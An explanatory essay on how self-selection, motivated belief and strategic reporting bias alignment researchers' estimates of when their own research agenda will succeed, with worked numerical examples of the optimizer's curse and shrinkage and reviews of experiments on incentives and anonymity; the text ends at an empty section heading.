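# How self-selection and incentives bias researchers' estimates of when their own agenda will succeed

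## What a time-to-success estimate is and where it can go wrong

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend, and keep doing it as they become more capable. No single method is generally agreed on, so the field has many research agendas, each a program of work that pursues one approach to a problem, with a stated definition of success. A time-to-success estimate is a person's stated probabilities that an agenda will have succeeded by given dates, including the probability that it never will. Funders and planners usually get these estimates from insiders, the people now working on the agenda. Insiders know the work best, but they also chose it, and their funding, recruits and reputations depend on it.

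"Agenda" is a loose term. The work grouped under one can share similar methods, similar aims, or just a set of leaders and collaborators. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* is the third annual review of the field, and the Shallow Review's *Methodology* page puts the number of agendas at about 70. One entry, *Pragmatic interpretability*, covers researchers who use light tools to look inside AI models for specific dangers, such as a hidden goal, without seeking a complete account of how the model works. They hope to build monitoring and control tools with measurable effects on safety.

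A funder cares when an agenda will succeed because alignment work has a deadline. A method that matures in twenty years is of limited use if the systems it was meant to make safe arrive in ten. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note on allocating resources under uncertainty about AI progress, separates the probability of each arrival date from the good that a strategy would do if that date were right. Strategies that take a long time to work are most valuable if advanced AI comes late. To apply this to an agenda, the funder needs to know how long the agenda will take to succeed.

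### A curve rather than a date

Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities or dates from experts. In the 1970s, decision analysts at the Stanford Research Institute developed an influential version called probability encoding. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein, 1975) described it as extracting and quantifying a person's judgment about uncertain quantities. The structure matters because people answer badly without it. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007), a review of the engineering literature, even claims that analysts cannot get accurate probabilities by simply asking someone for a number.

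A good elicitation produces a curve. Stael von Holstein and Matheson (1978), in *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, use the cumulative distribution, which gives the probability that the true value of a quantity will be no higher than each possible value. For an agenda, the horizontal axis is time and the height of the curve is the probability of success by each date.

Suppose a researcher gives an agenda a 30% chance of succeeding by year 10, a 45% chance of succeeding by year 20, and a 40% chance of never succeeding. The remaining 15% is the chance that it succeeds after year 20, so the total chance of success is 60%. If asked how long the agenda will take, the researcher could honestly answer "ten years", because half of that 60% falls in the first ten years, which makes year 10 the median date if the agenda succeeds. The researcher could also honestly answer "more than twenty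 years", because the chance of having succeeded doesn't reach 50% until after year 20. There is no average time to success across all outcomes, because the agenda has a 40% chance of never succeeding.

Forecasts of AI progress have the same problem. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) discusses the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's probability distribution for when AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The distribution peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. He reaches 50% by 2030, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord complains that almost everyone who hears "four years" will understand something like three to five.

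With curves instead of single dates, a funder can calculate each agenda's chance of succeeding by the time advanced AI arrives. Suppose the funder thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in year 10 or year 20, whatever happens to the agenda. The invented agenda then has a 37.5% chance of succeeding in time (half of 30% plus half of 45%). A slower rival with a 10% chance by year 10 and 65% by year 20 also has a 37.5% chance. If the funder moves to four-to-one odds on year 10, the first agenda drops to 33% and the rival to 21%.

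Surveys of the field do not necessarily collect time-to-success estimates. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security work, and 53 did so. Respondents scored areas from 1 to 5 on importance and on tractability, which measured how strongly they agreed that about $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. Eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows, averaged 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability among eight raters. Those scores are compatible with the raters expecting success in five years, in thirty or never. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions disadvantage slow research.

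The survey also shows how easily a sample of experts becomes a sample of insiders. Its organizers started their invitation list with researchers who were first authors on key papers in each area, and they told respondents to rate the areas they knew. This is a sensible way to find knowledgeable people, but because the answers were anonymous, nobody could check whether respondents had favored their own areas.

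### What counts as success

Two people can hold the same beliefs about the world and still report different dates if they define success differently. Stael von Holstein and Matheson test whether a quantity is well defined by asking whether a clairvoyant could give its value as a single number without asking for clarification. "The price of wheat in 1980" fails this test because the clairvoyant would need to know the kind of wheat, the quantity, the day and the exchange.

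An estimate of when "interpretability succeeds" depends heavily on what counts as success. One researcher might say it has succeeded once a tool reliably finds hidden goals that colleagues have planted in current models. Another might wait until researchers can explain any safety-relevant behavior in any model. The first could say 70% by year 10 and the second 10%, even if they expect the same research results.

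People who disagree about whether alignment is nearly solved may be using different criteria for success. *Alignment is not solved* reports that one measure of misbehavior, agentic misalignment, fell to essentially zero with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 and has stayed there, but argues that many current methods will fail in the same way once models act in ways people cannot follow. The work is finished if success means eliminating misbehavior on that measure, but the hard part has not begun if it also means aligning models whose actions people cannot follow. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, but maintains that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

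Agendas also aim at different problems. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* page links 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values and six to the difficulty of building systems that accept shutdown or correction. An agenda may also pay off without being finished. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even a hopelessly incomplete agenda could give future AI researchers a direction to pursue. If the question's writer doesn't specify whether that counts as success, the respondent decides, and a respondent who would like an early date can choose a lenient definition without saying anything false.

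### Scoring forecasts against outcomes

There are standard ways to judge forecasters once the outcomes are known. A base rate is how often comparable projects have succeeded or finished on time. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated person gives many events a 30% chance, about 30% of them happen. The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

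Suppose that insiders give each of ten agendas a 60% chance of succeeding by year 10, and two succeed. Counting success as 1 and failure as 0, the squared difference between forecast and outcome is 0.4² = 0.16 for each success and 0.6² = 0.36 for each failure. The average is 0.32, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% throughout. Someone who knew only that the base rate was 20%, and gave that figure every time, would score 0.16. Those forecasts would be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing among the ten. Someone who gave 60% to the two that succeeded and 10% to the rest would score 0.04. Insiders are worth asking because they might be able to distinguish the agendas this well.

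Experts tend to underuse base rates. Stael von Holstein and Matheson suggest that neglect of general information, the record of similar cases, may be the most important error in intuitive judgment. In their example, the better estimate of a new aircraft's maintenance costs lies somewhere between the low figure its design suggests and what similar aircraft have cost to maintain. They concede that little general information exists for many long-term forecasts. This is a problem for alignment, where few agendas have reached a clear end, so a base rate has to come from other fields, and someone has to decide which fields are comparable. The Brier score is also of limited practical use, because a twenty-year forecast can't be scored until twenty years have passed, long after the grant has gone out, and each agenda supplies only one outcome.

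### The parts of a stated date

Without outcomes to score, the alternative is to ask what could have pushed an answer off course. For a single figure, such as the even-odds date if the agenda works at all, the possible errors fit in one sum:

stated time = true time + error everyone shares + self-selection + motivated belief + strategic reporting

"True time" here means the estimate that the available evidence supports. The actual date of success also depends on luck, which no respondent can be expected to predict. Shared error is anything that misleads the whole field in the same way, such as a common assumption about how fast experiments will run. Self-selection is the filtering that occurs because people choose which agenda to join, stay in or answer surveys about. Motivated belief is a sincere belief shifted by what the believer wants or needs to be true. Strategic reporting means stating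 an estimate other than one's own to influence the audience. The stated date can be earlier than the researcher believes, to please a funder, or later. Stating a later date is one form of pessimism signaling, which means giving lower odds or later dates than one believes, to look serious or loyal or to avoid embarrassment.

With invented numbers:

| Component | Years | Running total |
|---|---|---|
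| True time | 20 | 20 |
| Error everyone shares | 0 | 20 |
| Self-selection | −7 | 13 |
| Motivated belief | −3 | 10 |
| Strategic reporting, to please funders | −2 | 8 |
| Strategic reporting, to look sober | +4 | 12 |

This researcher believes success is 10 years away but says 12. If a funder promised anonymity, and so removed every reason to misreport, the researcher would say 10, which is further from the truth. Making an estimate more honest can therefore make it less accurate, and vice versa.

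Opposite errors can also cancel completely. If the last entry were +12 instead of +4, the stated figure would be 20 years, which is exactly right, even though four distortions affected it. So a plausible answer isn't evidence that the respondent is unbiased. The accuracy wouldn't be dependable either, because if pessimism went out of fashion and the last entry fell to zero, the same person would say 8 years.

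The sum is a way to keep track of errors, not a model of how researchers think. The terms may interact, since a person who joined out of enthusiasm may also have a stronger motive to stay hopeful. On long projects, the errors may grow in proportion to the true time, and multiplying would then work better than adding. The probability of never succeeding needs its own sum, and its terms may not rise and fall with those for the date. Comparing insiders with other researchers will not reveal the shared error, because both groups make it.

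A single figure also doesn't show whether the researcher's distribution is too wide or too narrow. Stael von Holstein and Matheson distinguish displacement bias, which shifts the whole distribution up or down, from central bias, which makes it narrower than the person's knowledge justifies. A researcher with central bias can be right about the middle of the distribution and still be far too sure of it.

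### Motivational and cognitive bias

Decision analysts sort such errors by cause. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, define a cognitive bias as a systematic departure from the answer that a formal rule, such as a law of probability, would give. A judgment shows motivational bias when it is influenced by how desirable an event, outcome or choice is. Someone who starts from a colleague's guess of ten years and adjusts too little has made a cognitive error, and would make it even about an agenda they had no stake in. If the same person leans toward ten years because a grant depends on it, the error is motivational.

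Different motives bias estimates in different ways. The manual by Stael von Holstein and Matheson describes a project manager who overstates how well a new project will perform in order to keep its funding, a sales manager who forecasts low so that the actual figures will look good, and an expert who hides real uncertainty because someone in that position is supposed to know. The corresponding errors in a time-to-success estimate are a date that is too early, a date that is too late, and too much confidence in the date.

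Montibeller and von Winterfeldt's motivational category covers both deliberate slanting and distortions the person is unaware of. They note that software developers give overly optimistic completion times even when nobody is pressuring them and they have nothing to gain. The sum above splits the category into motivated belief and strategic reporting, because anonymity might remove strategic reporting but can't change motivated belief. For wishful thinking about outcomes, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite work on games of chance, expert foresight, and project costs and durations. They found only anecdotes for the tendency to shade estimates in favor of an option one wants chosen, which is closer to a researcher's position before a funder.

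The distinction between cognitive and motivational biases matters most for remedies. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt class some cognitive biases as easy to correct. Neglect of base rates is one, since the analyst can ask for the base rate separately and then combine it with the evidence about the case at hand. Overconfidence is hard to correct, though it shrinks somewhat when the analyst fixes the date and asks for a probability ("how likely is success by year 10?") instead of fixing the probability and asking for a date. They regard every motivational bias as hard to correct. Hypothetical bets can help. A person who names year 10 as the even-odds date should be willing to take either side of a bet on it, but most experts strongly prefer one side. For alignment agendas, even correcting for base rates is harder than it sounds, because someone must choose the comparison class, and a motive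 can bias that choice too.

Self-selection is separate from both systematic error and incentives, because it can bias a group's estimates without either. Suppose researchers had no stake in the answer and made only random errors when judging each agenda. The people who joined any one agenda would still tend to be those whose errors made them too optimistic about it.

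## Self-selection: why people who join an agenda tend to overrate it

An example shows how much optimism choice alone can create. Suppose that many new researchers each compare the same five agendas, and that every agenda will actually take 20 years. Each estimate has an independent random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 6 years, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall between 14 and 26 years. Each researcher then joins the agenda that looks fastest.

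The lowest of five such estimates is on average 1.16 standard deviations, or about 7 years, below the mean. Joiners therefore expect their agenda to take about 13 years. They have joined the agenda whose difficulty they happened to underestimate most, even though none of them was thinking wishfully or misreported anything.

Researchers who considered an agenda and decided against it are slightly too pessimistic about it. A fifth of the researchers join any given agenda, and all the estimates for it still average 20 years, so the remaining four-fifths must average about 21.7. This creates an own-agenda gap, which is the difference between researchers' estimates for their own agenda and other researchers' estimates for the same agenda, after adjusting for each person's general optimism. Here the gap is 8.7 years, with 7.0 coming from the joiners' optimism and 1.7 from the others' pessimism.

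The estimate a funder gets depends on the mix of people asked. Asking everyone, with four people who passed for each one who joined, gives the correct 20 years. Asking equal numbers from the two groups gives 17.4 years, even though it looks balanced. Asking only insiders gives 13.0 years, and asking more of them doesn't help. If twenty insiders agree on 13 years, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems, because they all went through the same selection.

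The gap comes from errors on which people differ. A researcher who is five years too optimistic about every agenda still ranks the five correctly, so general optimism doesn't create a gap. If everyone overrates one agenda, perhaps because of an exciting but misleading result, the shared error draws people in but doesn't create a gap either.

### How large the effect can be

When decision analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the highest, that option tends to turn out worse than estimated. This happens even if each estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to rank highest when the analyst has overestimated it. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The winner's curse in contract bidding is similar, in that the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost of the job. In much the same way, researchers have probably underestimated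 how long the agenda that looks fastest will take.

The decision can still be a good one. In *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) attributes the problem to the naive estimate of the chosen option's value. In the example, a researcher who wants a fast agenda has no better rule than to pick the one that looks fastest, but would be wrong to keep believing the 13-year estimate.

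The bias grows with the number of options. With the same errors and the same true time of 20 years, someone who picks the faster-looking of two agendas expects it to take 16.6 years. With ten agendas to choose from, the estimate falls to 10.8 years, and with thirty it falls to 7.7. The Shallow Review counts about 70 agendas in the field, though few newcomers can have considered more than a handful. The bias also shrinks in proportion to the errors. If their standard deviation is halved to 3 years, someone who picks the fastest-looking of five agendas expects it to take 16.5 years.

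The bias is smaller when the agendas truly differ in how long they take. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their original paper gives simulation results for a choice among three options. Applied to agendas whose time estimates have 6-year errors, these results imply that joiners are 5.1 years too optimistic if all three agendas take equally long. If the true times are 6 years apart, joiners pick the fastest agenda 73% of the time and are 3.2 years too optimistic. At 12 years apart, they pick the fastest 92% of the time and the bias falls to 1.3 years. A simulation error in the original paper made the bias shrink much faster as the spacing grew, and would have implied a bias of only 1.3 years at the 6-year spacing.

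A funder adds a second round of selection if it asks one insider from each of the five agendas for an estimate and backs the one who names the earliest date. Each insider's estimate is already the lowest of five, so the funder is picking the lowest of 25. On average, that insider estimates 8.2 years for an agenda that needs 20.

These figures assume that people choose an agenda only by how soon they expect it to succeed. Many will have joined because of a supervisor, a job offer or a skill they already had. If half of the joiners chose for reasons unrelated to their estimates, the average estimate among joiners would be 16.5 years instead of 13.0. Others choose an agenda because they think it is likely to work at all, or would be important if it did. Self-selection then inflates their estimates of its probability of success or its importance, and may not affect their estimates of when it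 will succeed.

### Correcting an estimate by shrinkage

The first example made every agenda equally slow, which is unrealistic and unfair to insiders. Suppose instead that true times vary around 20 years, also with a standard deviation of 6, and the errors stay the same. A low estimate is then partly due to random error and partly due to the agenda really being fast.

The estimates now spread more widely, with a standard deviation of √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5 years. The lowest of five estimates averages 10.1 years, but the agenda it describes actually takes an average of 15.1. Joiners are therefore 4.9 years too optimistic on average, though the agenda they choose is also 4.9 years faster than the average agenda. A planner who distrusts them and assumes the all-agenda average of 20 years is 4.9 years too pessimistic.

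Shrinkage corrects the joiners' error without throwing away what they know. It moves an estimate toward the average for comparable cases, and moves it further the less reliable the estimate is:

shrunk estimate = average + k × (estimate − average)

k = variance of true times / (variance of true times + variance of errors)

Both variances here are 36, so k is one-half and the right correction is halfway to 20. The table compares each researcher's chosen agenda with the four they reject.

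| | Average estimate | Average true time | Estimate after shrinking halfway to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda joined | 10.1 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| Agendas passed over | 22.5 | 21.2 | 21.2 |

Shrinking removes the bias from both rows. It also applies to the first example, where the true times did not vary, so k is zero and the right answer is 20 years whatever the estimate.

When some estimates are more reliable than others, shrinkage can change which agenda looks best. Suppose a speculative new agenda seems 10 years from success, with an error of 12 years, and an established one seems 13 years away, with an error of 3. The new agenda's k is 0.2, so its estimate moves to 18 years, while the established agenda's k is 0.8, so its estimate moves only to 14.4. Someone who compares the raw numbers will pick the new agenda. Self-selection should therefore distort estimates most for agendas that nobody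 understands well yet, because a large error is more likely to make them look best.

Technology companies face this problem when they run many randomized experiments and adopt whatever performed best. Berman, Zhang and Zhao explain in *Valuing Winners* (2026) that this rule favors treatments whose measured results are high partly because of statistical noise. Mudd and colleagues report in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) that their correction outperformed existing methods in simulations and in real evaluations at Meta. A company with many finished experiments can measure how much true effects vary, but an alignment researcher who wants to calculate k has very few finished agendas to work from.

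A wrong guess about the average can undo the correction. Suppose agendas truly average 30 years, but the researcher thinks they average 20. The agenda that looks fastest out of five will then, on average, appear to need 20.1 years but actually need 25.1. Shrinking the estimate halfway toward 20 barely changes it, so it remains about 5 years too early. Overestimating the spread of true times also makes the correction too small. If their standard deviation is 6 years but the researcher assumes 12, k is 0.8 instead of 0.5. In the earlier example, the shrunk estimate would then be 12.1 years for an agenda that needs 15.1 years.

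### Whether people correct enough

Self-selection leads researchers to overrate their agendas only if their judgments contain noise that differs from person to person and they shrink their estimates toward the average agenda by less than that noise warrants. A researcher who shrinks them by the right amount can join the agenda that looks best and still give an unbiased estimate of when it will succeed.

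Estimates of when research will succeed are plausibly noisy. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked AI researchers when unaided machines would outperform humans at every task. The answers put even odds 17 years away when researchers were asked for the year by which the probability would reach a given level, and 34 years away when they were asked for the probability by a given year. This wording effect is systematic and wouldn't produce an own-agenda gap by itself. But if a change of format can double the answer, the evidence doesn't constrain such estimates very tightly, which leaves a lot of room for individual error.

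Even rational people may not shrink their estimates enough to correct for self-selection. In *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004), agents reason correctly but start from different prior beliefs about which actions will succeed. Each picks the action that seems most likely to work, and so tends to pick one whose chances they have overestimated. They see nothing to correct because they think their own prior is right, rather than one noisy draw among many.

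Each agent in this model also thinks the others are overoptimistic, and can correctly attribute this to selection. In the five-agenda example, a joiner expects their own agenda to take 13.0 years and each of the others to take 21.7, while the people working on those agendas also expect theirs to take 13.0. Van den Steen derives further biases from the same mechanism. Agents overestimate how precise their estimates are, which for an agenda would mean a probability curve that is too narrow. They also credit their successes to their choice of action and blame failures on outside events. Van den Steen's *Skill or Luck?* (2002), an earlier working paper, argues that these biases hinder learning. For example, a researcher who blames every missed milestone on bad luck has little reason to revise their estimate.

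Experiments suggest that ordinary people shrink their estimates toward the average too little. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* (Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova, 2018) reports four studies with students and managers. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*, participants estimating house prices, job candidates' scores or the money in a jar were generally unbiased when they judged options independently, but significantly overestimated the most valuable option in a set. The overestimates were larger when the set had more options or when the true values were closer together, as the theory predicts.

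One of these experiments helps rule out the explanation that people inflate their estimates to justify a choice they have already made. Tuck School of Business' *Curb Your Enthusiasm* describes how participants looked at listing sheets for recently sold houses and picked the one they thought had the highest sale price. They overestimated its price, compared with their estimates for single houses assigned at random. In a follow-up, participants overestimated the prices of the houses they would later choose, before they had a choice to defend.

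Complicated information makes the problem worse. In Feiler and Tong's *From Noise to Bias*, people chose a new product to launch and forecast the demand for it. Their forecasts were unbiased for products considered in isolation but too high for the products they chose. When the experimenters presented equivalent information in a more complicated form, the forecasts became noisier and overconfidence in the chosen product grew. The evidence on an alignment agenda is far messier than a product brief, which is a reason to expect more bias, although researchers also spend much longer studying it. In the experiments, adding a second, independent forecast for the chosen product significantly reduced the overconfidence, even though both forecasters had the same information. In the example where true times vary, a second researcher picked without regard to their opinion of the agenda would give the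 correct estimate of 15.1 years on average.

Past projects are a natural source for the average, but the record of them is also skewed by selection. Jehiel (2018), in *Investment strategy and selection bias*, models investors who look up earlier projects that gave the same signal as their current one, and invest if those projects paid off on average. The record contains only projects that somebody carried out after getting a favorable signal of their own, so these projects are better on average than the full set that would have looked equally good to the new investor. When higher signals go with higher returns, investors become overoptimistic and invest too much. Alignment researchers who compare their idea with past agendas face a similar problem, because ideas that nobody else found promising never became agendas.

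### An experiment on self-selected entrants

Camerer and Lovallo's 1999 experiment tested self-selection more directly, by changing the invitation that brought people into the laboratory. *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (Danková and Servátka, 2019) describes the experiment's design and reports a replication attempt. In each round, players decided simultaneously whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight of them. Entrants who ranked within that capacity shared $50, with more going to higher ranks, and every other entrant lost $10. Players who stayed out neither gained nor lost money.

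Each session had 12 rounds in which chance determined the players' ranks and 12 in which skill did, measured by puzzles or a quiz on sports and current events. Players did not learn their ranks until the end. For half the sessions, the invitation warned people that their earnings would depend on their skill, so those who were confident in their trivia knowledge could choose to take part. The measure of overconfidence is how much the entrants' combined profit falls when rank depends on skill instead of chance.

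| Experiment and invitation | Profit per round, ranks by chance | Profit per round, ranks by skill | Fall in profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camerer and Lovallo, ordinary invitation | $19.79 | $10.83 | $8.96 |
| Camerer and Lovallo, skill mentioned | $13.96 | −$13.13 | $27.09 |
| Danková and Servátka, ordinary invitation | $25.21 | $23.75 | $1.46 |
| Danková and Servátka, skill mentioned | $33.33 | $28.54 | $4.79 |

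Each entrant beyond the market's capacity lowers combined profit by $10, so Camerer and Lovallo's results imply roughly 0.9 extra entrants per round when ordinary recruits bet on their own skill, and 2.7 when self-selected recruits did. In the rounds ranked by skill, the self-selected entrants lost money on average. Players also forecast how many people would enter, and these forecasts indicate that the extra entry came mainly from overconfidence, not from underestimating the number of entrants. Camerer and Lovallo explain the self-selected group's behavior as reference group neglect, meaning that people who had volunteered because they were good at trivia failed to allow for their rivals having volunteered for the same reason.

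Danková and Servátka's replication casts doubt on this. Six of Camerer and Lovallo's eight sessions contained only men, whereas the replication recruited 59 men and 59 women. The fall in profit was again larger in the self-selected sessions, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.43). In a regression, self-selected participants entered less often. This result came from the women among them, who did worse on the quiz than the men and sensibly stayed out more. A second experiment, which used an addition task, found no effect of self-selection on entry.

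The game is also an imperfect model of a research agenda. Players competed for a fixed number of places, while one agenda can succeed without making another fail. The experiment is most relevant to whether people consider how they and those around them came to take part, and whether they do seems to depend on the people and the task. The evidence from house prices and product forecasts is closer to the agenda problem because it concerns estimates of a chosen option's value.

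### The selection argument applied to AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, made a version of this argument in *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, before the current generation of AI systems existed. The piece assumes that people's predictions of when human-level AI will arrive depend on their knowledge of AI and also on somewhat independent factors, such as general optimism. It also assumes that people who are more optimistic about AI progress are more likely to enter the field, and that the most optimistic are more likely to specialize in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which aims at human-level ability in every area. If so, experts are more optimistic than randomly chosen people would be if they knew everything the experts know.

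The argument also assumes that the predictions rest on personal judgment, since others could check an explicit procedure for bias. AI Impacts thought that AI predictions depended heavily on judgment, and concluded that experts' predicted dates were probably too early, especially those of AGI researchers.

AI Impacts drew its evidence from a collection of predictions associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI. AI researchers gave earlier dates than people outside the field. Futurists gave slightly earlier dates than AGI researchers, although AI Impacts warned that the samples for these other groups were small and ambiguous.

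AI Impacts conceded that expertise could explain the differences. AGI researchers may have given earlier dates because they knew something other researchers didn't. Wishful thinking could have produced the same pattern. The two versions of the five-agenda example illustrate this difficulty. In both, joiners give much earlier dates than everyone else, but their agenda is no faster than the rest in one version and several years faster in the other. A funder can't tell from a gap between groups which situation applies.

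AI Impacts made a bolder argument about the size of the bias, reasoning that it was probably no larger than the gap between the groups because most of the alternative explanations would also widen the gap. That limit is not firm, because AI Impacts also allowed that expertise could make estimates either earlier or later. If knowing more about AGI made people more cautious, the selection bias would have to be larger than the gap to produce the observed dates. AI Impacts also placed most of the bias in the smaller, more optimistic group, which matches the arithmetic above, where the one-fifth who join account for four-fifths of the gap.

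It also noted that sorting people into groups doesn't bias the average if each group is weighted properly. But AI and AGI researchers supplied most of the predictions. Of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded, 80% targeted these researchers, and about half of those targeted AGI researchers in particular. Of the collection's 41 public statements since 2000, 13 came from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers.

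The conclusion that these dates were decades too early now looks weaker, because AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected. Researchers' own forecasts have also moved closer to the optimists'. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the date by which machines had an even chance of outperforming humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Self-selection could still have biased forecasts toward early dates, with a larger error shared by the whole field pushing them later. The argument is still a good reason to suspect that insiders are more optimistic about an alignment agenda than outsiders are. It is weaker evidence that alignment researchers as a whole are too optimistic, because people also join the field out of worry about AI.

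### Who answers the question

A funder who asks everyone still hears only from those who answer, and willingness to answer may depend on what people think. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* argues that people who expect human-level AI soon have more reason to talk about it in public. The period a writer covers can also bias the record. If ten people write books about the year 2050 and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century, those who expect it before 2050 will mention it and the rest may not. A reader who collected these predictions would conclude that everyone expects it by 2050. Essays about what an agenda might achieve in the next five years could mislead a funder in the same way.

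Surveys should suffer less from this. AI Impacts points out that answering a survey takes little effort and is usually anonymous, and that people mostly decide whether to answer before they see the questions. It very roughly estimated that public statements put human-level AI less than a decade earlier, at the median, than surveys did.

Grace and colleagues checked for participation bias in their 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI venues. Most groups responded at similar rates, and respondents from the four venues added that year had similar opinions to those from the two venues covered in 2022. These checks make it less likely that one part of the field dominated the results. They can't rule out that people with particular views about AI were more willing to respond within each group, because the views of those who didn't respond are unknown.

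A survey about individual agendas is more exposed to self-selection, because the invitation makes its subject obvious and insiders have more to say and more reason to say it. In their survey of AI reliability and security work, O'Brien and colleagues told people to rate the areas they knew, so respondents partly chose whether to answer area by area. Suppose that in the five-agenda example 60% of an agenda's insiders respond, but only 15% of the researchers who passed on it. Outsiders outnumber insiders by four to one in the field but only equal them in the sample, and the average drops from 20 years to 17.4. This can happen even if the funder invites every researcher in the field.

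## Sincere wishful belief and deliberate misreporting

Even if a funder hears from every researcher, deliberate misreporting or wishful thinking can distort the predicted dates of success. Paying for accuracy or granting anonymity can discourage deliberate misreporting, but neither necessarily changes what researchers sincerely believe.

A motivated belief still has to seem reasonable to the person who holds it. Kunda (1990) describes how people reach the conclusions they want through ordinary reasoning, while their motive influences which thoughts and methods they use. A researcher who wants an agenda to succeed soon can't just decide to believe that it will, but she may find it easier to remember an experiment that worked than two that failed.

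### Three researchers who write "8 years"

Suppose that Anna, Maria and David each write in a grant proposal that their agenda will take 8 years.

Anna privately thinks it will take 20. Her error comes entirely from strategic reporting, and she would say 20 in an anonymous survey or if she had bet money on the answer.

Maria also used to think her agenda would take 20 years to succeed, but she has said 8 in so many pitches that she now believes it. Her strategic reporting has become motivated belief. She would give the same estimate anonymously and bet on it. Paying her for accuracy would help only if it made her question the pitch.

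David has always believed his agenda will take 8 years, because he reads encouraging results and skips the rest. He may interpret each paper sensibly, but the selection of papers still biases his estimate. His belief is motivated if he skips discouraging papers because he dislikes them, but he could reach the same estimate without any motive if his colleagues send him only successes and he hasn't noticed.

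Payment would probably come too late for David if he first heard of it when he opened the survey. *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation and Directional Motivation on the Optimistic Bias*, a master's thesis (MacDonald, 1995), describes a 1983 experiment by Philip Tetlock in which people judged a defendant's guilt. People normally give too much weight to the evidence they see first in such a task. This effect shrank when they expected to justify their verdict, but only if they knew this before they saw the evidence.

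A funder who compared proposals with anonymous answers would catch Anna, whose two figures differ by 12 years. Maria and David would each give the same figure both times, and the funder might mistake their consistency for reliability.

### Paying people to finish quickly or predict accurately

If people tend to believe what they want to be true, giving them a reason to want an early finish should make them predict an earlier one. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker, 2008) describes two tests of this by Buehler, Griffin and MacDonald (1997). In one, a telephone survey about tax returns, people who expected a refund, and so would gain by filing early, finished their returns an average of 12 days later than they had predicted. People who expected to owe tax finished only 4 days later than predicted. The two groups filed at about the same time.

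People who get refunds may differ in other ways from people who owe tax, so the other test assigned the incentives at random. Students practiced on two anagram puzzles, predicted how long the next one would take, and then solved it. Some of the students could earn money for finishing quickly. Some of that group could also earn $2 if their prediction was within a minute of the actual time, and another $2 if it was within 30 seconds.

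| What the experimenters paid for | Average prediction (minutes) | Average actual time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither speed nor accuracy | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| Speed | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| Speed and accuracy | 5.8 | 5.5 |

Brunnermeier and colleagues read the figures in the last two rows off a graph, so those figures are approximate. Paying for speed made the students faster, but it lowered their predicted times by more. The students earned nothing extra for predicting a low time, so their optimism was probably sincere, although some may have wanted to impress the experimenter. Paying for accuracy removed the optimism, so payment can sometimes correct a belief as well as a report. The conditions were unusually favorable, though, because the students had just done two similar puzzles and would find out within minutes whether their predictions were right.

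An experiment by Byram, also from 1997, found a similar effect of paying for speed. People paid a flat fee to fold an origami figure predicted a median of 7.8 minutes and took a median of 8.8. When faster folders earned more, the median prediction fell to 5.0 minutes, but the median time fell only to 7.8.

Payment for accuracy has worked less well elsewhere. In MacDonald's thesis, the three people with the most accurate predictions won $25 each. In the first experiment, this prize had no significant effect on predictions, but people who could win it worked more slowly, averaging 7.9 minutes instead of 5.6. They therefore underestimated their times by about two minutes, while people with no accuracy prize were nearly right on average. The second experiment did not replicate this result. Brunnermeier and colleagues point out that someone paid only for accuracy can predict a long time and then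 work slowly enough to match it.

MacDonald also recorded what people were thinking as they made their predictions. Those offered a prize for accuracy were more likely to average their earlier times, while those offered a prize for speed were more likely to discount those times and expect to improve. This is the process Kunda describes, in which a motive influences people's answers by affecting the method they use to reach them.

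Some of that expected improvement was real, since people in the second experiment finished faster when they could win a prize for speed. *Wishful Thinking* (2009), a review of research on desire and optimism, notes that people with some control over an outcome can assume they will take strong steps to bring it about. An early predicted date may therefore partly reflect a plan to work harder. Alignment researchers can decide how hard they work, but they have much less control over whether their approach is possible.

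Anonymity has also reduced optimism in an experiment. *The social implications of planning* (Pezzo, Pezzo and Stone, 2006) had people predict how long a task would take, either aloud to an experimenter they had already met or anonymously. The spoken predictions were too short, as predictions of this kind usually are, but the anonymous ones were not. The spoken predictions were also less closely related to how long each person took. If a funder's meetings have the same effect, they would make every agenda seem faster and make it harder to tell fast agendas from slow ones.

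### Why optimism might respond to incentives

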